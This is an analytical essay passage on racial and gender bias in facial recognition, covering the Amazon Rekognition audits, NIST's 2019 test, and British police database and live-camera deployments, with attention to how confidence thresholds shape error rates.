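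*Gender Shades* also provides some direct evidence that coverage would differ between groups, in a chart of IBM's scores from 2017. On a scale from 0 to 1, lighter-skinned men and women had scores close to 1, while darker-skinned women had scores from about 0.75 to 1. A threshold of 0.99 would have kept nearly all the lighter-skinned people and discarded many of the darker-skinned women. The chart covers the old version of IBM's software, and the new version's scores may have been more even.

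IBM's figure is still the right one for a customer who discards classifications with confidence scores below 99% and can handle those cases another way, such as by asking the person or leaving the field blank. A customer who has to label everyone needs the auditors' figure.

### Whether the scores should have counted

Wood, who had also answered the ACLU, replied for Amazon in the AWS post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He wrote that nobody can judge the quality of such software without disclosing the confidence threshold. He said he did not know which threshold the researchers had used, and that the results were very different at the recommended level.

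*Note to Press*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made the argument more fully. The software has only two possible labels, so it can always name the likelier one, and the score shows the customer whether that label is nearly certain or close to a guess. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99% or more wherever a wrong classification could harm the people in the pictures, and Kairos also told customers that its labels came with a confidence level. ITIF argued that the auditors had overstated the problem by treating all labels alike. It cited IBM's figure of 3.46% as evidence, but mistakenly gave the first audit's result as 16.97% instead of 34.7%.

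Buolamwini answered these objections in a post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarised. She correctly pointed out that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. IBM's own result suggests that some errors survive a 99% threshold, but it does not show how many of Amazon's 85 or so errors would have. She also cited NIST research that people who use face analysis often keep the default settings. This is the better reply, because Rekognition returned a label even when the score was low. The documentation that ITIF quoted gives the example of a face labelled male at 90%. Customers had to discard such labels themselves, and a customer who simply read the labels would have got the auditors' results.

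On 3 April 2019, 26 researchers defended the auditors in an open letter that called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. The Star's *Amazon schooled on AI facial technology by Turing Award winner* (2019) named among them Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the award, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the researchers argued that tests must reflect real conditions, and that the sheriff's office in Washington County did not follow Amazon's advice about thresholds. The sheriff's office example is a weak answer to the objection about gender labels, because the office was using Rekognition to match faces, and its treatment of similarity scores is little evidence of how any customer treated the scores on gender labels.

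Wood's own post contains stronger evidence for the auditors. He wrote that face analysis mostly helps people search a catalogue of photographs, and that they often accept a lower confidence level to get more results. If that was the ordinary use, customers usually set the threshold below 99%, and the errors at low confidence were part of what they got. In a search for women, such an error might mean only that a picture of a woman was missing. In a product that could deny someone a service, the 99% recommendation would apply, and the relevant numbers would be the error rate and coverage at that threshold, which neither Amazon nor the auditors published.

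Raji and Buolamwini conceded part of the point in their paper. Citing the gap between IBM's figure and their own, they wrote that future audits should consider how results vary with the confidence threshold. Amazon returned a score with every label, so they could have used the same August test to report the error rate and coverage for each group at 50%, 90% and 99%.

### The outdated version

The auditors tested Amazon's software in August 2018 and published the results in January. In between, in November, Amazon released what Wood called a significant set of improvements. ITIF complained that press coverage had confused the past with the present, which is a fair criticism of headlines about what Amazon "is" selling. By January, nobody outside Amazon could tell from the August figure how well the current version worked. The first audit had shown how much a new version could change results,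 with Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women falling from 20.8% to 1.5%.

Buolamwini replied that customers sometimes keep using older versions, and asked how many had adopted the new one. Wood's post gave no adoption figures, which would have shown how far the August result still applied to Rekognition as customers were using it. The 31.4% figure remained true of the product Amazon was selling in August 2018. Analysis and peer review take months, so if a newer release were enough reason to dismiss a result, almost every outside audit could be dismissed.

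Wood did report a test of the new version, in which Amazon ran its gender classification on more than 12,000 pictures, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. With 1,000 women per group, a gap close to the one found in August would have been obvious, so this is reasonable evidence that the update helped, or that the gap disappears at some threshold. It is impossible to tell which, because Wood, who had criticised the auditors for not sharing their confidence levels, did not state the test's threshold, error rates or coverage.

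The open letter also objected to Amazon's use of ethnic groups. People within one ethnic group can have very different skin tones, so a result for African Americans as a whole could hide a higher error rate among those with the darkest skin. Using the parliamentarians' portraits would have avoided this problem and allowed a direct comparison with the August results.

Wood wrote that Amazon had been unable to reproduce the study. Buolamwini told a second congressional committee in June 2019 that the company had falsely claimed she had not made her method available. Her thesis had been public since 2017, and the portraits were free for non-commercial use. IBM and Microsoft could not accept the licence, so they built comparable sets from the published instructions and got similar results. Amazon could have done the same, although tests of a newer version of its software would not necessarily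 have reproduced the old version's errors.

The two sides also disagreed about who had refused to talk. Wood wrote that the researchers had not acknowledged or accepted Amazon's direct offers to discuss and collaborate on the results. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reported that Buolamwini had emailed Jeff Bezos the previous summer, which is compatible with Wood's account.

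### Gender classification and face matching

Amazon's most important objection, unrelated to thresholds, was that face analysis and face recognition are different features. Wood argued that they are built with different technology and trained on different data. Face analysis identifies general attributes such as a smile, glasses or a beard, and cannot tell one bearded man from another. A test of gender labels therefore cannot measure how often Rekognition would match an innocent person with a suspect. ITIF made the same argument against The New York Times, which had moved from a study of gender labels to Amazon's marketing of face recognition to the police. ITIF added that police do not use software to find out the gender of the people they meet.

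Buolamwini responded that recognition is one of several face analysis tasks, and that any system that processes faces needs to be checked for bias. Recognition and gender classification both start by finding the face in the picture, so software that fails to detect dark-skinned faces will fail at both tasks. Her audits could not measure this failure because they left undetected faces out of the error rates.

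The open letter disputed that face analysis and face recognition were completely different technologies. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quoted the letter's conclusion that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other". The signatories noted that developers can train face analysis software on face recognition data, so a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data could harm both.

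A 31% error rate in gender labels is a good reason to test the matching software, but it does not imply a 31% error rate in matching, or any other particular rate. Amazon was right that the study did not measure police face recognition, and anyone who cited it as if it did was mistaken.

Wood then made the same inference in reverse, using a test of face matching to answer a study of gender labels. He reported that Amazon had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. If face matching and gender classification are as different as he said, this result has no bearing on the gender labels. He also did not say whether the software missed any correct matches.

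The claim that police do not use gender classification is hard to check. Buolamwini replied that police could use it to narrow a search. In her May testimony she cited a report by The Intercept that IBM had given New York police tools for searching video by skin tone, hair colour and facial hair. The report shows police interest in searching by appearance, but it concerns another company's software and attributes other than gender. Neither side produced a case of an American police force relying on Rekognition's gender labels.

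The letter, as quoted in BGR's *AI Researchers Scold Amazon For Selling Flawed Face-Recognition Tech To The Police*, pointed out that no law provided for audits of how customers used Rekognition, and that Amazon had not disclosed who those customers were. Because Amazon knew its customers but withheld their names, it was poorly placed to dismiss a test for not reflecting how they used the product. This weakens Amazon's objection, but it doesn't establish that the police used the feature.

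More than 70 researchers had signed the letter by June 2019, according to Buolamwini. The best evidence on the technical point came at the end of that year.

### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

In December 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of face recognition itself. The study ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American arrest records, border crossings, visa files and applications for immigration benefits.

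Grother and colleagues agreed with Amazon about the earlier research. They wrote that two well-known studies, which people had widely cited as evidence against face recognition, had evaluated gender classification instead. Classification software has a fixed set of categories built in, while recognition software contains no built-in information about any particular person. They advised anyone who reports bias to state which kind of software they tested.

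They also found that most of the recognition algorithms they tested had different error rates for different groups. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China instead had low false match rates for East Asian faces. In the arrest photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men.

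Such a gap matters because most systems apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, a system falsely matches strangers from one group once in 10 million comparisons and strangers from another group once in 100,000. By the formula for database searches, a search of 25,000 faces from the person's own group would return a false match about 0.25% of the time for the first group and 22% for the second. A higher threshold would reduce both rates, but the second group could still have many more false matches than the first.

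Grother and colleagues criticised academic studies for hiding differences in false match rates between groups. Many of these studies set a separate threshold for each group so that the false match rates are equal, then compare only the missed matches. A police force that uses one threshold for everyone would see quite different error rates. NIST advised reporting both false matches and missed matches for each group at the threshold in use.

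The results for one-to-many searches were more mixed. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, quoted NIST's finding of higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI arrest photographs. But some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cited this to question whether bias is inherent in the technology. This is a fair inference about what good software can do, but it is not a reliable guide to products that NIST did not test.

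NIST's study did not include Rekognition. Developers chose whether to submit their software, and Wood had explained in January that Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside AWS. The study therefore showed that the auditors had been right to worry about face recognition in general, but not how large the racial gap was in Amazon's version or whether a 99% threshold would remove it. The algorithms tested were also prototypes that could differ from the products on sale, and Grother and colleagues advised users to measure the accuracy of their own system on their own pictures.

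The audits also left out how people use the results. This matters most where officers work from a ranked list without a threshold, as in Washington County. There, a search for someone who is not in the database returns the same number of wrong faces for every group, so the outcome depends on the person reviewing them. Grother and colleagues noted that studies had found that people did this task poorly in some cases and unevenly in others, with performance varying by the race and sex of both the reviewer and the face.

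## The British police database search: a threshold raised and then lowered

Grother and colleagues advised users of face recognition to test their own system on their own pictures. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, came close to doing this when it commissioned a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The results persuaded police chiefs to raise the threshold, but they lowered it again a month later because officers were getting fewer leads.

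The Police National Database pools records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and other agencies, including Police Scotland. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody images. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera, a doorbell or a phone. Cognitec's software returns a list of similar faces, which a trained operator checks. If the operator sees a match, an investigating officer reviews the pictures again and must find other evidence before acting.

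A false match in such a search can make someone in the database a suspect in a stranger's crime. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody images include large numbers of people whom the police never charged.

### The laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, the version the police used. The test used 401 volunteers, some from agencies for actors and extras and some from the police cadets. Their pictures were custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera photographs, and selfies. The laboratory put one portrait of each volunteer in a database with about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

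It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose portrait was in the database, and 3,914 in which it left the volunteer's portrait out. This let it measure missed matches as well as false ones, which neither the ACLU nor Amazon had done. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

The laboratory also published both kinds of result at five threshold settings. The last five columns show false positive identification rates from the searches for volunteers who were not in the database.

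| Threshold | Right person returned | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The press mostly quoted the figures for the 0.80 threshold. At that setting, the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% rate for white women. This ratio is unreliable because the lower number is so small. The 0.04% rate for white subjects has an equally large standard error, which suggests that all the errors came from one volunteer. The difference between the groups is still real, as chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time.

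Ratios can also make a stricter setting look worse. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 increases the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate from about 4 to about 140, but it also shrinks the gap between the rates from 39 percentage points to 5 and makes people in the database safer, whatever their race.

At 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the rate of missed matches now differed by race. The software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers, so police using this setting would miss Black suspects more often than others.

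Police searches differ from the test in image quality and database size. The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly well posed, but a still from a security camera may be neither, and the laboratory warned that scores shift with picture quality. The police database holds 19 million images, about 106 times as many as the 180,000 in the test. By the simple formula for database searches, this increase would raise a false positive rate of 2.7% to about 94%. That figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes every search is equally likely to produce a false match, whereas the errors in the test fell mainly on certain groups. Even so, police should see more false matches than the laboratory did at any given threshold.

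### The threshold police would not disclose

The laboratory did not report which threshold police used. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to tell reporters.

The Home Office wrote that, at the setting police used, the software would find the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate at thresholds of 0.80 or below but not at 0.85. If the Home Office took its figure from the same results, the police threshold was roughly 0.80 or lower, and the false positive rate for Black subjects was at least about 5.5%. At a threshold of 0.70, that false positive rate would have been 51%.

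The department said the same results showed that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". At 0.80, the groups with significantly higher rates were women, Black and Asian people, and everyone under 42, who together make up much of the population. The description is fair in one sense, because a false match of this kind can occur only when the person in the picture is missing from the database. But that circumstance is limited only if police rarely search for people they have never photographed, and the Home Office gave no figure for how often they do.

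### A month at the higher setting

In *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that her department received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024 and that ministers first heard of the bias that October. The department published the final report in December 2025.

Days later, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. Their article, for the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, the journalism unit of the civil liberties group Liberty, drew on NPCC documents. The NPCC had ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the following month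 the NPCC reversed the change.

At 25,000 searches a month, the fall meant about 10,500 fewer lists of possible matches a month. The forces described these as lost "investigative leads", but a list of strangers who look like the suspect does not help an investigation. The published figures do not show how many of the lost leads were correct.

Let m be the share of searches for someone who is in the database, d the share of those searches that return the right person, and F the false positive identification rate. Leaving aside searches that return only wrong faces for someone who is in the database:

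share of searches with a result = m × d + (1 − m) × F

The fall from 56% to 14% could occur if the pictures were as good as the laboratory's but few of the suspects were in the database, or if the pictures were poor and half the suspects were in it.

| Per 100 searches | Clear pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects in the database | 14 | 50 |
| Right person returned, lower threshold | 14 | 45 |
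| Only wrong faces returned, lower threshold | 42 | 11 |
| Right person returned, higher threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Only wrong faces returned, higher threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Correct leads lost | fewer than 1 | 32 |

In the first case, the higher threshold removed almost no correct leads, and the forces were complaining about the loss of false matches. In the second, they were right to object, because the higher threshold removed 32 of their 45 correct leads.

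Some evidence from Scotland supports the first case. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* covers 3,813 searches that Police Scotland made of the same database in 2023–24, before the threshold changed. The force recorded 57 positive matches or leads, equal to 1.5% of searches. If other forces had about the same success rate, most of the lists that disappeared in 2024 had not been producing useful leads. But forces may not record every useful match, and a correct match can fail to help a case for other reasons, so the Scottish figure is only a rough guide.

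The NPCC could have settled the matter easily. The software scores each match, so forces could have taken the leads that other evidence later confirmed and counted how many scored below the new threshold.

### Why officers prefer more matches

If the Scottish rate held everywhere and every one of those leads depended on the lower threshold, officers would look through 28 extra lists for each lead they would otherwise have missed. That is little extra work for a detective with a rape case and no other clue. Even if the true number were several hundred, a force might accept it for a serious crime.

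A wrong match also affects the officer and the person in the custody photograph differently. An officer who rejects the match loses a few minutes, but if the officer accepts it, the person in the photograph may face questioning or arrest. A stricter threshold protects that person, but the officer notices that searches have started to return no matches. The officer must still check any matches that do appear, because police rules require human review at any threshold.

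In 2025 the police inspectorate also urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that had a usable image, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

Amazon answered the ACLU's test by citing its recommended confidence threshold, but the sheriff's office in Oregon had used a lower one. In Britain, a national police body ordered a higher threshold but could not keep it in place. A vendor who answers a test by citing a recommended threshold therefore needs evidence that customers follow it.

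### Human checks and the critics

The Home Office's main defence was that the software does not make decisions, because the two human reviews and other evidence are also required. It said these safeguards had existed before the laboratory's report, and that the police had since reissued their training and guidance. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025.

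This is a good reason not to read a false positive rate of 5.5% as a rate of wrongful suspicion. The laboratory tested the software without the human review. But nobody had published how often reviewers catch the errors, and forces may not learn of every mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee the forces, attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design in its statement, APCC (2025).

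Wilding and Boffey suggested that thousands of suspects could have been misidentified, since police had run more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. That is possible, but it is a guess, because a suspect is misidentified only when an officer accepts a wrong face from the list, and the number of searches does not show how often that happened.

Pete Fussey, a professor who had independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if users accept racial and gender bias. The answer is no for clear pictures, because at a threshold of 0.85 Cognitec's software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database, and the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in false positives between groups. Neither Fussey nor the police had the figures to answer the question for stills from security cameras.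 Fussey also said that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and this objection applies even if the higher threshold caused the police to miss correct leads.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, objected to the secrecy. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. By then the Home Office had held the draft findings for about 20 months. During that time the police raised the threshold and then lowered it, and the regulator was not in a position to question either decision.

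Cognitec objected that updates since version 5.5, the version tested, had made matching more accurate and significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The current version was 5.9. This is a fair defence of the product Cognitec was then selling, but not of the software the police used. The laboratory had tested version 5.5 because the police were still using it.

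### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office had meanwhile bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and essentially the same database. Idemia's scores use a different scale, which runs into the thousands. The highest score for a wrong face was 3,051, and the lowest for a right one was 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave no false matches or missed matches for any group.

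This is a much better result than Cognitec's, which could eliminate false matches only by missing 8% of the right people. It does not prove that the bias is zero, because the volunteers included just 60 Black women. Even with no false matches among them, the true share of Black women who would be falsely matched could be as high as 5%. The wide gap between the scores for right and wrong matches makes a rate that high unlikely on pictures of this quality.

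With 19 million faces, some strangers would probably score above 3,051, and the police would need a higher threshold. The test suggests they could set one without missing many matches, because at 6,040 the software still found the right person 99% of the time. Going much higher would bring back differences between groups. At 7,727, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the laboratory did not find this difference statistically significant. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias", which is true at only some settings. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test is more careful, stating only that there are settings with no statistically significant bias. It adds that policing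 can consider later changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy". If officers again find that a strict threshold gives them too few leads, the police can lower it again.

### The inspection of 2026

The government asked the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. The Home Office had expected the Idemia algorithm to be in use by then, but the inspectors still found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the forces they inspected were still using Cognitec's algorithm.

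CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, leaving officers with about 216,000 lists to check. The share had been 56% before the brief change in 2024 and 14% during it. The inspectorate may have counted differently from the NPCC, and officers may have uploaded better pictures, but a share of 74% would be unlikely if the threshold were anywhere near the stricter one.

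The inspectors' findings on those checks are the most serious challenge to the Home Office's defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

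These findings show that the police could not count on human review to correct every false match, though not that review usually fails. The threshold therefore mattered more than the Home Office had allowed. CaraComp also reports that police did not always log their searches. Without a log, a person wrongly treated as a suspect may never learn why, and the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence that there were none.

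The inspectorate also found that officers had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Better images would help with the problem the forces raised in 2024, because a clear image of the right person is more likely to score above a strict threshold.

Ben Russell, the NPCC's facial recognition lead, said the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week before her report came out, the government had announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

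## Live facial recognition in Britain and claims of no bias at the setting in use

British police also use face recognition on crowds. A camera, usually on a marked van, films people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a comparison scores above the threshold, the system alerts an operator, and officers decide whether to stop the person. Forces accused of racial bias have replied that tests found no statistically significant difference between groups at the threshold they use. That is accurate, but at a strict threshold the tests produced so few false alerts that they could easily have missed a difference.

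### One face in 1,000 or four alerts in five

The Metropolitan Police made ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers watched the last six and described them in Fussey and Murray (2019), *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The system raised 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Officers dismissed 16 after looking at the pictures and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that eight matches were right and 14 were wrong.

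The researchers' well-known 81% error rate is the share of alerts (34 of 42) that nobody verified as correct. It includes the alerts for four people who got away and 16 alerts that officers dismissed on sight. The officers were probably right about most of those 16, but they did not check. Of the alerts they did check, 64% were wrong.

The Met's figure of 0.1%, as Verdict reported, counted wrong alerts per face scanned. At that rate, 34 wrong alerts would come from about 34,000 faces, so the error rate could be given as 34 in 42 per alert or about 34 in 34,000 per face. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had also calculated errors per alert in 2018.

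The two measures are linked by the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Let w be that share, T the share of those people whom the system finds, and F the false positive identification rate:

share of alerts that are wrong = (1 − w) × F / [(1 − w) × F + w × T]

According to Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, the Met's older software wrongly flagged about 0.1% of people who were not on the watchlist and correctly flagged about 72% of those who were. At those rates, if one passer-by in 3,000 is on the watchlist, 81% of alerts are wrong. If one in 300 is, 29% are wrong with the same software and threshold.

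Police have argued that officers catch the software's mistakes. In Fussey and Murray's counts, officers did reject 16 alerts, but most of the people they stopped and checked had been misidentified. The researchers described a "presumption to intervene". They also thought a court might well find the trials unlawful because no law explicitly authorised them, a problem that better software would not fix. The Met saw a draft and declined its right of reply. Big Brother Watch's *Sky News & others* (2019) called the technology inaccurate and lawless.

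### The 2023 test of the Met's software

The Met and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the NEC software they both used. In the summer of 2022, 405 volunteers joined the crowds at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff, and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in all. Mansfield, who wrote the laboratory's report, then ran the video against a watchlist of some 178,000 custody images, about 20 times the size of the largest the police had used. He used the larger watchlist to try to produce enough errors to compare groups. He did this both with and without the volunteers' own portraits in the watchlist, as in the laboratory's later test of the database software.

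The last three columns show how many volunteers triggered at least one false alert. White volunteers made 45% of the passes, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positive identification rate | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
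| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mansfield expected one false alert per 6,000 passers-by at the software's default threshold of 0.60, with a watchlist of 10,000. He found a statistically significant imbalance against Black people at 0.56 and 0.58 but not at 0.60 or above, and recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher "where operationally possible".

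The police have relied on this finding ever since. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* carefully states that some settings have "no statistical significance between demographic performance". Big Brother Watch (2023) took the same results as confirmation that the software is biased and that police can only mitigate the bias through settings. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use of facial recognition tech* (2023) pointed out that the Met's earlier trials had run at 0.55, lower than any setting in the test. But those trials used older software, and its scores may not be comparable.

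### What seven people can show

Fussey objected that the sample was too small to support the Met's claim of no bias, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The Met maintained that the test had found no statistically significant bias at thresholds of 0.6 or higher. This describes the finding accurately but does not answer the objection about sample size.

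Part of the difficulty is the test's definition of fairness. Mansfield treated a system as equitable if any difference between groups was not statistically significant. A smaller test is less likely to produce a significant difference, so a system can pass because the test was too small.

About 55% of the volunteers in the three groups were Asian or Black. If race made no difference and three people triggered false alerts, there would be a 17% chance that none of them was white. Even that result, the strongest possible sign of bias against Asian and Black people, would not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With six people, the chance drops to about 3%, so the difference would be significant only if none of the six was white. If Asian and Black people actually triggered false alerts at four times the white rate, a test with six false alerts, each from a different person,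 would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Around 20 people would give a good chance of finding it.

At 0.60, with the looser face detection, seven people triggered false alerts, and none of them was white. Chance would produce this about 1.5% of the time. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, an age group that made up only about a quarter of the volunteers. Chance would put all seven in a single age group about once in 4,000 times. Mansfield nevertheless classed the differences by ethnicity and age as not significant. A test that compares average error rates can miss such a pattern when a handful of people cause all the errors, which may explain his result. Picking out a pattern after seeing the data makes it look more striking than it is, so these calculations don't prove bias at 0.60, but they do make the test poor evidence that there is none.

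At a threshold of 0.64, there were no false alerts to compare between groups. By the rule of three, finding none among 111 Black volunteers is still consistent with up to about 2.7% of Black people triggering a false alert against a watchlist of that size.

The low number of false alerts gives the police a better argument. If a system leads to few mistaken stops, an uneven distribution of those mistakes harms few people, and Mansfield also allowed a system to pass on this ground. This argument supports a claim of little harm at the setting in use, not a claim of no bias. It also depends on how many faces the police scan.

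Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs in 2023 that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Essex Police's impact assessment later promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts even between groups, but that figure came from the test of NEC's software, and Essex used Corsight's. Big Brother Watch spotted the mistake, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

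### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100. Big Brother Watch later accused the force of deploying a system it "had not even tested", which is a slight overstatement. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), an Essex Police document, describes a trial on police officers in July 2024 that produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45. The force also had American test results from the vendor, which showed only small differences in false matches between Black and white people.

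In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's cameras in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It wrongly identified six people, four of whom were Black, though Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, quoted the study's conclusion that this was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If the errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time, so the result is suggestive but rests on very few people. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) nevertheless states that neither of its two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

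The second study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), reused the 2022 videos. At a threshold of 55, the software found 89% of the people on the watchlist, far more than in Chelmsford. Only three volunteers triggered false alerts: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The laboratory acknowledged that these were too few to reveal differences between groups. Lowering the threshold to 45 raised that number to 27, and the false alert rate was 3.52% for Black volunteers and 0.12% for white ones.

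Nobody has established why the two tests identified such different shares of the people on the watchlist. The laboratory compared the volunteers with good portraits taken the same day, in sunny weather, and both studies found that conditions affect performance. The county's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two teams together to explain the difference, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

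One of the force's own checks fits the Cambridge result better. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, police reran that day's footage at a threshold of 40. Jennings reports that four more people on the watchlist appeared to have walked past, though the pictures were not conclusive. The live system had correctly identified four people, so it may have missed half of the people on the watchlist who walked past.

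### When the system finds Black suspects more often

The Cambridge study also found that the system correctly identified Black people more often than others. At a setting of 55, if 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, it would identify about ten more Black people than white people. One of the researchers, the criminologist Matt Bland, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black.

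A system that recognises white people on a watchlist less often than people of other races would do harm, even though the police have a reason to look for everyone on the list. Two people wanted for the same crime would face different chances of arrest because of their race, and the victims of white offenders would be less likely to see an arrest.

A stricter threshold reduces false alerts, but it need not close this gap. If correct matches of white people tend to score lower, raising the threshold can discard more of them. The laboratory's results for Corsight show the two kinds of unfairness behaving differently:

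| Threshold | Black men found | White men found | False positive rate, Black people | False positive rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 87% | 80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

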